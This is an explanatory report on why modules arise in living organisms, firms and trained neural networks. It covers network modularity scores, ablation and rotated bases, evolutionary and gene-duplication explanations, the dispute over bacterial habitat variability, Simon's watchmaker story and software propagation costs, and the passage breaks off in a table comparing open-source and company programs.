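# Modules in organisms, firms and trained neural networks

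## What a module is and why the question arises

A system is modular when its parts work nearly independently of one another. A mammal digests food with one set of organs and breathes with another. A company's payroll office can replace its software without involving the warehouse. Biologists, economists, neuroscientists and engineers have studied why such divisions exist. AI safety researchers took up the subject later because they want to understand what happens inside artificial neural networks, and they could study a modular network one part at a time.

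In a 2019 blog post, *Evolution of Modularity*, the independent AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out the puzzle behind much of this work. Organisms are modular at many scales. A protein subunit keeps its function when fused to another protein, a bacterium follows a different chemical when experimenters swap its receptor circuit, and a fly with particular genes manipulated grows legs in place of antennae. Genetic algorithms also evolve designs, such as logic circuits, by randomly altering a population of candidates and copying the best scorers into the next generation. The resulting designs work, but in Wentworth's words "they're a mess", with no parts that anyone could lift out. Wentworth asked why biological evolution produced modules and these simulations did not, since both vary designs blindly and keep the better ones. He took his answer from Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, whose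 simulated circuits became modular when the task kept changing in a modular way.

Researchers disagree about whether trained neural networks are modular. The usual test counts a network as modular if separate tasks use separate sets of neurons. Most transformer-based models, the family that includes today's language models, do badly on this test. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that the test is at fault, because a network's computation can divide cleanly even when no single neuron is specialized.

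### Training as a kind of selection

An artificial neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight* and adds up the results. It then passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The output is the neuron's *activation*. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each image or sentence the network processes.

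Training usually starts from random weights. A *loss* function measures, as a single number, how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. *Gradient descent* works out for each weight how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \alpha \frac{\partial U}{\partial w_i}$$

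Here $U$ is the loss and $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step many times. Nobody assigns a job to any neuron, so people have to look for the parts afterwards.

A *selected system* is one whose structure results from repeatedly keeping the variants that do better, through evolution, competition or training. Including training needs some justification, because gradient descent works on a single network with no rivals or offspring, and it calculates improvements rather than finding them by chance, as evolution does. Edouard Harris, in a comment on Wentworth's *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), called training "a form of selection without competition".

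Part of the case for counting it anyway is mathematical. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a single network, with no population, that changes by blind mutation. Each step adds a small random number, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, to every weight. If the loss does not rise, the change stays. If the loss rises by $\Delta U$, the change stays only with probability $e^{-\beta \Delta U}$, so a larger $\beta$ makes rejection more likely. Because only changes that raise the loss can be rejected, the weights drift towards lower loss. Whitelam and colleagues showed that, in the limit of very small mutations, this drift is gradient descent with a learning rate of $\beta\sigma^2/2$, plus random noise that averages out over many runs.

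The equivalence with gradient descent does not cover every kind of evolution. Schemes in which populations of networks interact, or in which mutations rewire the network, do not reduce to simple gradient descent, and those schemes most resemble biology. Training is selection in the sense that small changes survive according to how they affect the loss, but it has no population or mating and usually leaves the wiring unchanged. Even if the equivalence were perfect, selection alone could not explain modules, because genetic algorithms also use selection and they produce tangled solutions.

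Wentworth hopes for a *selection theorem*, a mathematical result that derives some feature of a system from the kind of selection that produced it. Existing examples include the coherence theorems. Roughly, these state that if nobody can use trades to drain a system's resources without giving anything in return, the system behaves as though it maximised the expected value of some utility function. But in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, Wentworth pointed out that an ideal financial market resists such exploitation and still has no utility function, because its prices depend on the path by which wealth moved among the traders. On modularity, he wrote in 2021 that there were experiments but, as far as he knew, no general theorem. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he still called the question of how trained networks represent the structure of their environment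 wide open.

### Who connects to whom

The word "module" has a structural sense and a functional one. Structurally, a module is a part whose elements affect one another much more than they affect the rest of the system. Functionally, it is a part whose removal causes the loss of only one function. Biologists make a similar distinction. In *The road to modularity*, Wagner, Pavlicev and Cheverud call a network of interactions modular if it divides into "relatively autonomous, internally highly connected components". They define a functional module separately, as features that act together in some discrete physiological function.

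The structural sense is the easier one to measure. Draw the system as a network of nodes and links, divide the nodes into groups, and ask how good the division is. Counting the links that run between groups won't do. As the physicist Mark Newman noted in *Modularity and community structure in networks* (2006), one can get that count down to zero by putting every node in the same group. A good division has fewer links between groups than chance would put there. Newman's score, $Q$, expresses this as a sum over groups:

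$$Q = \sum_{c} \left[ \frac{L_c}{m} - \left( \frac{d_c}{2m} \right)^2 \right]$$

$L_c$ is the number of links inside group $c$, $m$ is the number of links in the whole network, and $d_c$ is the group's degree, the number of link ends that touch its members. The squared term is the fraction of links expected inside the group by chance. If we cut every link in the middle and rejoined the $2m$ loose ends at random, a given end would belong to group $c$ with probability $d_c/2m$, and both ends of a link would belong to it with probability roughly $(d_c/2m)^2$.

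Two triangles joined by a single link form a network of six nodes and seven links. Each triangle has three internal links, and its nodes have degrees 2, 2 and 3, for a total of 7. If each triangle is a group, it contributes $3/7 - (7/14)^2 \approx 0.18$, so the modularity $Q$ is about 0.36. Moving the node at one end of the joining link into the other group lowers $Q$ to 0.12, and putting all six nodes in one group lowers it to exactly 0. For $g$ groups of equal size, $Q$ cannot exceed $1 - 1/g$, which is 0.5 for two groups.

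A score of 0.36 means little on its own. Researchers normally report the $Q$ of the *best* division they can find, and a search through many divisions will turn up accidental clusters in any network. The two triangles show this on a small scale. If we rewire the links but keep every node's degree and allow at most one link between any two nodes, the six nodes can form only three other patterns. Their best divisions score 0.20, 0.12 and 0.12. So 0.36 is high by comparison, but the baseline is well above zero.

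Larger random networks behave the same way. *Comparing community structure identification* (2005) reports that a random network of 128 nodes and 1,024 links can reach a $Q$ of 0.208. This matters for Wentworth's puzzle because people had been inferring evolutionary causes from high scores. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (2004) objected that claims of an evolutionary mechanism for modularity rested, at best, on $Q$ being "large enough", and on an unstated assumption that random graphs score low. *When are networks truly modular?* (2006) proposes running the same search on a randomised copy of the network with the same degrees, and measuring how much higher the real network scores.

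For neural networks, researchers must also decide what counts as a link, such as a large weight or a correlation between two neurons' activations, and their choice affects the score. Other graph measures, such as the normalised cut (the connection weight between groups relative to each group's total), require the same decision. Wentworth told AXRP that such measures are "hacky", good enough to recognise a very modular network but not the right concept. He thought the right concept should concern the information that flows between subsystems, but he had no replacement to offer.

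### What fails when a part is gone

The functional sense of "module" comes from *ablation* experiments, which remove part of a system, or set its activity to zero, to find out which functions depend on it. In humans, brain injuries can serve the same purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists people who cannot recognise faces and people who cannot see motion, all otherwise cognitively normal.

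One such case is not conclusive. If damage to part A ruins face recognition but spares motion vision, recognising faces may just be the harder task and suffer first from any injury. Researchers therefore look for a *double dissociation*, in which removing part A harms only function A and removing part B harms only function B. A difference in difficulty cannot explain both results. However, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) reviews evidence that experiments which damage one site at a time can mislead researchers about causes, even when they find a double dissociation.

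In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), Béna and Goodman had already tested whether a system with well-separated wiring also has well-separated functions. They built a network in two halves, each with 100 densely interconnected neurons, and each half received its own handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the two digits, depending on whether they had the same parity (both odd or both even). To solve this, the halves need to exchange only one bit, odd or even, and each can otherwise process just its own digit. They varied the fraction $p$ of possible links between the halves, which determines the structural score $Q = (1-p)/2(1+p)$, and measured in three ways how far each half specialised in its own digit.

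At $Q = 0.35$, about the score of the two triangles, the networks showed little or no specialisation. On two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise only when $Q$ exceeded 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the possible cross-links present. The 2025 experiments repeated the finding with smaller halves and new measures, including an ablation. In those experiments, specialisation also grew when neurons or cross-links were scarce, and disappeared when the two digits were strongly correlated. These are toy networks with imposed wiring, so the results don't show how often structure and function fail to match in brains or in large models. They do show that we can't infer function from a fairly high $Q$ alone.

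This report sets aside two other uses of the word. In a 1983 book on the mind, the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave nine marks of a mental module, including speed, automatic operation and innateness. The most important was informational encapsulation, meaning that the module cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines still look unequal after you have measured them. A liver or a sales department can be a module without any of these marks. Engineers also call neural networks modular because they build them from repeated layers and blocks. That describes the design before training, but not how the work is divided within the network afterwards.

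### Which axes to use

Functions can also be separable where no grouping of neurons separates them. This can happen because any search for modules starts from a *description*, the set of units and coordinates used to represent a system before dividing it up. The usual unit for neural networks is the single neuron. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth regards that choice as a guess, because he thinks people have to discover the right units and cannot simply pick them.

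A layer with two neurons has two activations, which one can plot as a point on a plane. A *basis* is a set of directions used as the axes of such a plot. The obvious axes are the activation of neuron 1 and the activation of neuron 2, but there is no mathematical reason to prefer them.

Suppose the layer carries two independent quantities, $a$ and $b$. Function A depends on $a$, and function B depends on $b$. Neuron 1 holds $a - b$ and neuron 2 holds $a + b$. Later layers recover $a$ by adding the two activations and halving the result, and $b$ by subtracting neuron 1's activation from neuron 2's and halving the result. With $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, ablation gives the following.

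| Set to zero | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Value reaching A | Value reaching B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Neuron 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| The sum direction | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The difference direction | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Removing either neuron corrupts both functions, so anyone testing one neuron at a time would conclude that the layer has no modules. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that one runs along the sum and the other along the difference, we find a perfect double dissociation in the same network. Saha and colleagues describe such modules as "simply rotated off the coordinate axes". Allowing rotation creates the same problem as with $Q$, because the more descriptions a search can try, the more likely it is to find one that looks modular by chance. Saha and colleagues therefore check the subspaces they find on data not used in the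 search.

Rotating the axes does not always help, because a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, so that features have to share neurons. This is called *superposition*. For example, the two-neuron layer can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart. When the first feature is active at strength 1, a readout along the second gives −½, and a later neuron that turns negative numbers into zero can remove this error. The arrangement works as long as the features seldom occur together. But three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, whichever way the axes point, and removing the first feature's direction weakens each of the others by a quarter.

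Modules can exist despite superposition. For example, the activity of four neurons could divide into two planes at right angles, with three grammar features in one plane and three meaning features in the other. Features within each plane would overlap, so none would have a direction to itself, but ablating the grammar plane would leave the three meaning features untouched.

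## Modules in living organisms

Some parts of an organism still work when experimenters move them, as with the protein subunits and bacterial receptors that Wentworth described. Evolution moves parts too. The gene network that controls throat teeth in some fish also came to produce teeth in the mouth. In butterflies, the network that patterns the wing also sets the position of the eyespots. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) gives both as examples of *co-option*, the reuse of an existing module for a new function. A network that depended heavily on its surroundings would be unlikely to still work after such a move.

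Other parts of the cell are harder to divide into modules. The ribosome, which builds proteins, has many pieces, but Wentworth notes in *Evolution of Modularity* that most of them have no obvious function of their own.

### Scores for whole networks

A *transcription factor* is a protein that switches genes on or off. *Evolutionary Models for Formation of Network Motifs and Modularity* divides yeast's network of transcription factors and their target genes into 18 groups, with a $Q$ of 0.50. At the coarsest level, five large groups correspond to broad functions: transport of small molecules, reproduction, protein production, protein breakdown, and metabolism. This match with function is better evidence than $Q$, because random networks can also have a high $Q$. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* notes that this is especially true of random networks with few links.

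However, structural modules do not always correspond to biological functions. *In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks* compares networks of interacting yeast proteins with randomly rewired copies. The real networks are significantly more modular, but their modules have little biological significance.

Random rewiring is also a crude baseline for metabolism, because most rewired cells could not live. *Environmental versatility promotes modularity in genome-scale metabolic networks* instead compares the gut bacterium *E. coli* with 1,000 random networks that have the same number of reactions, 831, and can live on the same 89 carbon sources. Here a module is a set of reactions that always operate together, which is not Newman's definition. *E. coli* has more of its reactions in such modules than about 97% of the random networks (p = 0.028).

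### The ability to adapt

*Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* sorts explanations for modules into two classes. Either selection favours modules because they give the organism an advantage, or they arise as a side effect of something else.

The best-known advantage is that a modular organism can adapt more easily, an idea Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg developed in 1996. A single gene often affects several traits, which biologists call *pleiotropy*. If a mutation improves the jaw but also shortens the legs, natural selection may eliminate it. If the jaw and legs are in separate modules, and each gene affects traits in only one module, the jaw can improve without changing the legs.

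*The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (Lorenz, Jeng and Deem, 2012) illustrates the benefit of modularity with Herbert Simon's story of two watchmakers. Each builds watches of about 1,000 parts, and phone calls keep interrupting them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so an interruption destroys only the one he is working on. If there is a 1% chance of a call as each part is added, Tempus finishes a watch with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about once in 23,000 attempts. Hora finishes a subassembly with probability $0.99^{10}$, or about 90% of the time.

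Mathematical models of evolution support this idea less than the story does. Lorenz and colleagues review a result by the biologist Allen Orr, who modelled organisms with $n$ independent traits evolving towards a single best combination. The rate of adaptation falls at least as fast as $1/n$, because a random mutation is less likely to improve a more complex organism. Welch and Waxman tested whether modules prevent this decline by letting each mutation affect only the traits in one module, and found that the $1/n$ decline remained. Their modules sped up adaptation when a single trait was badly adapted, but could slow it down when all traits were equally far from the optimum.

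Lorenz and colleagues think modules help under other conditions, namely when fitness has many separate peaks, the environment changes, and organisms exchange genes. Even then, selection acts on the organisms alive now, while the ability to adapt helps a lineage in the future, so a rival with a slightly more efficient tangled design can leave more offspring long before the environment next changes. Lorenz and colleagues answer that if the environment keeps changing, lineages that adapt faster will keep outcompeting others. This may be right, but it makes the explanation depend on frequent change.

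It's also unclear whether adaptable networks have to be modular by the usual measure, $Q$. *Evolution of Networks for Body Plan Patterning* compares two kinds of simulated gene network that lay out a body. One kind is more robust and better at evolving, but both have an average $Q$ of about 0.29.

Modularity may not evolve even when it gives an immediate advantage. Tosh (2016), in *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?*, evolved simulated networks with 96 inputs on a task where a modular design was known to do better than two non-modular ones. Connections switched on or off at random, with a probability of 0.001 per generation. Every run that proceeded by such small changes ended in a non-modular design, across many variations of the set-up.

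### Specialised patterns of gene activity

Espinosa-Soto and Andreas Wagner proposed an explanation for modules that does not require a changing environment. Cells in different parts of a body carry the same genes but switch on different ones. An organism therefore needs a single gene network that can settle into several patterns of activity.

One simulation evolved networks of ten genes, each either active or inactive depending on the genes that regulate it. For 500 generations, selection favoured networks that settled into one pattern of gene activity. For another 1,500 generations, it favoured networks that could also settle into a second pattern, depending on which genes were active at the start. Five genes had the same state in both patterns, and the other five differed.

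Modularity rose in most of the 200 populations. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner used a normalised score that is 0 for the average random network with the same degrees and 1 for the most modular of 1,000 such networks. In one population, the score of the best network rose from −0.1 to 0.7, and the five constant genes ended up in one module and the five changing genes in the other. A link between the two sets tends to do harm, because it either disturbs a gene that should stay constant or holds back a gene that should change, so selection removes such links. When all ten genes had to change together, modularity did not rise, which is consistent with this explanation. Adding a third pattern produced more and smaller modules.

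The resulting modules also made further evolution easier. Networks acquired a fourth pattern much faster when that pattern recombined the states of existing modules than when it was random. In this model, modularity made the networks more adaptable without selection having to favour adaptability directly.

Espinosa-Soto and Wagner think their mechanism suits body development better than explanations based on changing tasks. The gene network that divides a fly's body into segments is a robust module, and the demands on those segments seem unlikely to still fluctuate. But their model is very simple, with no gene duplication or loss, and they acknowledge that a proper test would require comparing gene networks across several related species, for which data were not available. The evolved networks are also sparse, with two or three regulators per gene, which could inflate their modularity scores.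 *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* corrects for this and finds that sparseness alone does not explain the modules.

Soyer (2007) reached a similar result with cell signalling in *Emergence and maintenance of functional modules in signaling pathways*. The simulation started with one receptor that coupled two signals to two responses. The pathway split in two under constant selection for separate responses, but the split lasted only while mutations rarely created new interactions between the existing proteins. Lorenz and colleagues explain that this kind of modularity is hard to keep because non-modular pathways can be just as fit, so populations drift towards them.

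### Copied parts

Gene duplication can produce modules without selection for them. *In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks* simulates this by copying a random protein with all its links, then randomly removing links from the original or the copy until the two share 90% of their partners. The simulation repeats these steps 300 times. Proteins with a common ancestor tend to keep common partners, which creates dense groups. According to Lorenz and colleagues, artificial networks grown by duplication can have a modular structure similar to that of yeast's protein network. Duplication could also explain why yeast's protein modules are so hard to match with functions, since copying alone gives them no particular function.

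Duplicated modules can later take on different functions. Calabretta, Nolfi and colleagues, in *Duplication of Modules Facilitates the Evolution of Functional Specialization* (2000), evolved simulated robots that had to pick up objects and drop them outside an arena. One group had a single control unit for each of the robot's four motor outputs. A second had two competing units per output from the start. A third began with one unit per output, which mutations could duplicate. Over 1,000 generations, the second and third groups performed about equally well, and both did better than the first. However, the units became much more specialised in the third group.

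Calabretta and colleagues describe how this happens. A new copy is identical to the original, so the robot at first behaves as before. Mutations then change when each copy takes control, for example when the gripper is empty or when it holds an object. Each copy adapts to the situations in which it is active, and after that the division of labour is hard to undo. Units that start out different do not go through this process, and each ends up taking part in many behaviours. The robots with duplication performed better than the simple ones at a duplication rate of 0.04%, but not at 0.02%.

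Tosh found that duplication could also get around the obstacle to gradual evolution, because copying an existing structure creates a module in one step. But duplication may matter less in real bacteria than in these simulations. Lorenz and colleagues cite evidence that *E. coli* acquired most of its transcription factors from other organisms by horizontal gene transfer. They add that a side effect can explain how modules first appear but not why modules persist when a non-modular design would work better.

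### Control of a large body

Another argument is that large organisms have to be modular, because otherwise they could not control their own bodies. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, each with millions of proteins. If every part affected every other, the brain would have to account for an enormous number of interactions just to move a hand. Instead, a few nerve signals are enough, because the muscles handle the rest. Similarly, a small amount of one hormone sets off a predictable response across the body.

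The fly with legs in place of antennae fits this argument, since a change to particular genes sets off the construction of a whole limb. But nobody has turned the argument into a model with measurable predictions. It also shows only that the body needs simple controls. The mechanism behind a simple control can still be complicated, just as a car's accelerator is easy to use however complicated the engine is. And the controls a body needs may not be the ones doctors want. For example, bodies regulate their own weight, but that regulation may work poorly where cheap food is plentiful.

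### The dispute over bacterial habitats

Most of this evidence comes from simulations. In *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007) looked for evidence in nature to test whether modularly varying goals, tasks that keep recombining the same subtasks, had made organisms modular. A bacterium must make the amino acid histidine when its surroundings lack it, and can import it when they don't. Obtaining each such nutrient is a subtask, and a variable habitat requires many combinations of these subtasks.

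Parter and colleagues ranked 117 species by how variable their habitats were. At the constant end were 35 species that depend entirely on a host. Next came 5 from specialised places such as deep-sea vents, 4 from open water, 42 that live both inside hosts and outside, 28 that live in several kinds of environment, and 3 from soil. For each species they took the known reactions from KEGG, a public database, and drew a network with chemicals as nodes and reactions as links. They left out substances such as water, which take part in so many reactions that they would connect almost everything. They then calculated a normalised score:

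$$Q_m = \frac{Q_{\text{real}} - Q_{\text{rand}}}{Q_{\text{max}} - Q_{\text{rand}}}$$

$Q_{\text{rand}}$ is the average score of 100 randomised networks with the same degrees, and $Q_{\text{max}}$ is the highest possible score for $M$ modules, $1 - 1/M$.

Modularity rose with habitat variability (correlation 0.63). But species from variable habitats also have larger networks, and size can affect the modularity score. When Parter and colleagues reduced every network to 60 nodes, the correlation was still 0.59. When they instead removed the effect of size statistically, the correlation fell to 0.24 (p = 0.02), so habitat variability accounted for about 6% of the remaining variation in modularity.

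They also showed how a constant habitat could destroy a module. *E. coli*, which moves between its host's gut and the outside world, has one pathway for making histidine and another for making purines, which are building blocks of DNA. Both pathways can produce an intermediate chemical called AICAR. *Buchnera*, a close relative of *E. coli*, lives inside aphids and constantly makes histidine for them. Its purine pathway can therefore rely on AICAR from the histidine pathway, and the two have partly merged. This saves enzymes, but it would work poorly in a cell that sometimes needed to stop making histidine.

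The bioinformatician Kazuhiro Takemoto then tested the habitat pattern in other organisms. Takemoto and Borjigin (2011), in *Metabolic Network Modularity in Archaea Depends on Growth Conditions*, found no effect of habitat in 45 archaea, single-celled organisms that form a separate domain from bacteria. They did not consider this a contradiction, because 41 of the 45 came from specialised or aquatic habitats, which left little variability to compare.

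The stronger challenge came from *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (Takemoto, 2013), which reanalysed 115 of the original bacteria with a newer reaction database. The correlation between habitat variability and modularity was −0.03 (p = 0.78), whereas the same method gave 0.31 (p = 0.0008) with an older database. So the additional data, not a difference in method, had removed the effect.

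On average, the update added 59% more chemicals and 69% more links to each network. In species from variable habitats, more of the new links joined chemicals already in the network, which tied existing modules together. In the host-dependent species, the update more often added new pathways, which can form their own modules. Takemoto offers this as a likely but unproven explanation. It fits the finding that networks lost more modularity when a larger share of their new links joined chemicals they already contained.

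Zhou and Nakhleh (2012), in *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures*, used enzymes as nodes and found the habitat trend in both the original bacteria and a larger set of 806 microbes. (Takemoto cites them as finding no correlation, which isn't quite right.) But the normalised score closely followed the number of enzymes, with a correlation of 0.85 across all their species. When they compared only microbes with similar numbers of enzymes, habitat had a significant effect in 4 of 16 groups. Chance alone would produce about one, so a weak effect may remain. Even then, causation could run the other way, because species with modular metabolisms might be better at colonising varied habitats.

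Evidence from animals is inconclusive. Takemoto (2015), in *Habitat variability does not generally promote metabolic network modularity*, tested whether species that live in a wider range of climates have more modular metabolic networks. Among 11 fly and 14 mammal species, only the enzyme networks of flies showed a convincing positive correlation, and the share of duplicated genes explained their modularity better than habitat did. The study included so few species that it could easily have missed a modest effect.

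Takemoto proposed growth conditions as an alternative explanation, because bacteria that live at very high temperatures had less modular networks. That finding may also depend on the database. In *Robust structure measures of metabolic networks that predict prokaryotic optimal growth temperature* (2019), Weber Zendrera, Sokolovska and Soula studied other network measures, such as link density, in 228 microbes. Several correlations with temperature changed sign when they included all known enzymes instead of only those in established pathways. They did not test $Q$, but its correlation with temperature could be affected in the same way. The comparison of *E. coli* with *Buchnera* is more reliable because it concerns two known pathways and does not depend on a score for the whole network.

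### Where the boundaries run

Zhou and Nakhleh also compared the modules themselves across 1,021 species. Many species had similar modularity scores but very different divisions into modules, and only close relatives had similar divisions. The modules often did not match known biological functions, whereas Parter and colleagues had reported a good match in species from variable habitats. If selection favours modularity in metabolism at all, it does not seem to favour one particular way of dividing the network.

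Limbs that serve similar functions can be made of different parts. A fish's pectoral fin and a dolphin's flipper are both distinct parts of the body, and both help the animal steer. The fin is a fan of thin rays, and the muscles that move them sit at its base, inside the body. The flipper evolved from the foreleg of a land animal and contains the bones of an upper arm, forearm, wrist and fingers. Someone who knew only that both animals needed to steer could have predicted a paddle, but not whether it would be divided into rays or into the segments of a leg.

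## Modules in firms and their products

People choose the departments of a company and the components of its products, whereas nobody chose how a fish's fin would divide into rays. Firms also compete, and bad choices can put them out of business. Their modules could therefore come from planning, selection or both.

Much of the research on modules in firms and their products starts from Herbert Simon's essay *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon, an economist and organisation theorist, called a system *nearly decomposable* when the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. One example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose the cubicles start at very different temperatures. After a few hours, cubicles in the same room are about equally warm, but the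 rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at one temperature.

In a nearly decomposable system, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. For example, a room's temperature eventually depends on the next room's average temperature, regardless of which cubicle the heat started in. Two rooms can therefore be independent over an hour but not over a week, and the structural definition of a module leaves out this effect of time.

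Simon thought that departmental boundaries work much like the walls, because two employees in the same department usually interact more than two in different ones. The economy also roughly fits the description, since a commodity's price depends mostly on a few other prices and some overall averages. Consumers are an exception, because their spending affects almost every industry.

### The watchmakers' sums

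Simon told the story of the watchmakers Hora and Tempus to explain why such systems are common. Hora completes 111 ten-piece assemblies per watch: 100 small ones, ten larger ones made from those, and the watch itself. Tempus assembles all 1,000 parts in one go and has to start again after every phone call. Simon estimated that, with a 1% chance of a call each time a piece is added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora.

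That is about twice the correct figure. To add $n$ pieces in a row without a call, a watchmaker has to handle, on average,

$$E(n) = \frac{(1/0.99)^n - 1}{0.01}$$

pieces, including those he has to put in again. For Hora, this comes to 10.6 pieces per assembly, or about 1,170 per watch. For Tempus, it comes to about 2.3 million, so the ratio is just under 2,000. Simon charged Hora only five pieces per attempt, roughly what a call costs him, although nine attempts in ten succeed and use all ten pieces. The correction does little harm to the argument. At ten seconds per piece, Hora would finish a watch in a little over three hours, and Tempus would need about 268 days without sleep.

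The rate of interruptions matters far more. If the chance of a call falls to 0.1% per piece, Tempus takes only about 1.5 times as long as Hora. If nobody calls, Hora is slower, because he has to put together 1,110 pieces instead of 1,000.

Simon warned against taking the numbers seriously, though he thought his assumptions understated the advantage of subassemblies. He also argued that no watchmaker is needed, because random processes can build complex things quickly if the intermediate forms are stable. Among complex forms, therefore, "hierarchies are the ones that have the time to evolve". But in the story Simon assumed that stable subassemblies exist and that both designs make equally good watches. The story is also about how a system is built, whereas near-decomposability is about how it behaves once it exists. The parts of Hora's finished watch could depend on one another as heavily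 as the parts of Tempus's.

### How far a change can spread

Engineers record the dependencies in a product with a *design structure matrix*, a square table with one row and one column for each component. A mark means the component in that row depends on the component in that column. In software, the components are usually source files, and file A depends on file B if A calls a function in B. Much of the evidence comes from software because researchers can extract these calls automatically, which they cannot do for the dependencies between the parts of a jet engine.

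MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, explain their measure with a system of six components, which we can treat as files. A calls B and C, B calls D, C calls E, and E calls F. A change to F might require a change to E, which might require one to C, and then one to A. Multiplying the matrix by itself finds all such chains of two calls, multiplying again finds chains of three, and so on. A second matrix, $V$, then has a 1 wherever a chain of any length connects two files, and also for each file paired with itself. The *propagation cost* is the fraction of its entries that are 1:

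$$\text{propagation cost} = \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i,j} V_{ij}$$

Here $N$ is the number of files. For the six files, the possible effects are as follows.

| File changed | Files it could affect | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 |
| B | A, B | 2 |
| C | A, C | 2 |
| D | A, B, D | 3 |
| E | A, C, E | 3 |
| F | A, C, E, F | 4 |

The numbers add up to 15 out of a possible 36, so the propagation cost is 42%. If F also called A, the chain would form a loop, and A, C, E and F would each depend on every file in the system. This would raise the propagation cost to 75%.

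A low propagation cost means that changes stay contained but, unlike a high value of Newman's $Q$, it doesn't mean that the files form groups. Six files with no calls between them would have the lowest possible propagation cost, 17%, and no module larger than a single file.

An earlier study, *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2006), used design structure matrices to compare the Linux operating system with the web browser Mozilla. Linux came from an open-source project, which publishes its code and accepts contributions from outsiders, while Mozilla began as proprietary software. The first version of Mozilla was significantly less modular than Linux. Its developers then redesigned it to be more modular, and the new version was significantly more modular than both the old one and Linux. Browsers and operating systems do different jobs, so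 the comparison between Mozilla and Linux is hard to interpret. The comparison between the two versions of Mozilla is more convincing, and the increase in modularity there resulted from a deliberate decision.

### One experiment per module

In an influential book published in 2000, the business scholars Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark explained why a firm would pay for such a redesign. They argued that a module should hide its inner workings behind a simple *interface*, a set of rules for how it connects to everything else. A team can then change the module's inner workings without consulting anyone, as long as it respects the interface. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) summarises the two kinds of innovation that Baldwin and Clark expected from this: teams can improve individual modules, and firms can mix and match modules from different designs.

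Modules benefit a firm by letting it accept or reject each experiment separately. Suppose a product has ten parts, and redesigning a part makes it one point better or one point worse with equal probability. If the parts only work as a set, the firm must take all ten new parts or keep all ten old ones. Most gains and losses cancel out, and the expected improvement is about 1.2 points. If the parts are modules, the firm can keep only the improved parts, for an expected improvement of 5 points. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin call this advantage "option value" in *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution*, and point out that nobody has to specify the future improvements in advance.

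This resembles the biologists' argument about adaptability, but managers, unlike natural selection, can foresee a later benefit and pay for it now.

The ten-part example leaves out the cost of agreeing on interfaces and assumes that the firm can tell which new parts are better. Simon described a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief would need to try about fifty billion billion combinations on average, but only about 500 settings if each dial clicked when it reached the right one. Markets for separate components can similarly help a firm judge each part on its own. Ethiraj and Levinthal note that personal computers have independent markets for processors and disk drives, so firms can learn how well each one performs. The modules inside Windows have no such markets.

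### Products that resemble their makers

In 1968 the computer scientist Melvin Conway proposed that organisations inevitably produce designs that copy their own patterns of communication. Programmers call this Conway's law, and management researchers call it the *mirroring hypothesis*. Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, state it by comparing a matrix of dependencies between tasks with a matrix of ties between people, such as regular communication, a shared workplace or a shared employer. If Bob's task depends on Alice's, and Carol's task is independent of both, the hypothesis predicts that Bob and Alice will have a tie and that Carol will have none with either. It does not specify whether people organise themselves around the product or the product comes to resemble the organisation.

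MacCormack and colleagues tested a looser version of this in their 2012 study. They expected loosely organised groups to write more modular software than close-knit teams, and compared pairs of programs with the same purpose. The loosely organised groups were open-source projects such as GnuCash, which had 138 contributors in 27 countries. The close-knit teams mostly worked for companies, and a "handful" of programmers at one site wrote GnuCash's counterpart, MyBooks. Company code is hard to get, so for several pairs they used software that a firm had written and later made public.

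| Type of program | Loose group | Propagation cost | Close-knit team | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash | 7.7% | MyBooks | 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord | 8.3% | StarWriter | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | 23.6% | StarCalc | 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux | 7.2% | Solaris | 22.6% |
| Operating system | Linux (smaller version) | 7.2% | XNU | 24.8% |
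| Database | MySQL | 11.3% | Berkeley DB | 43.2% |

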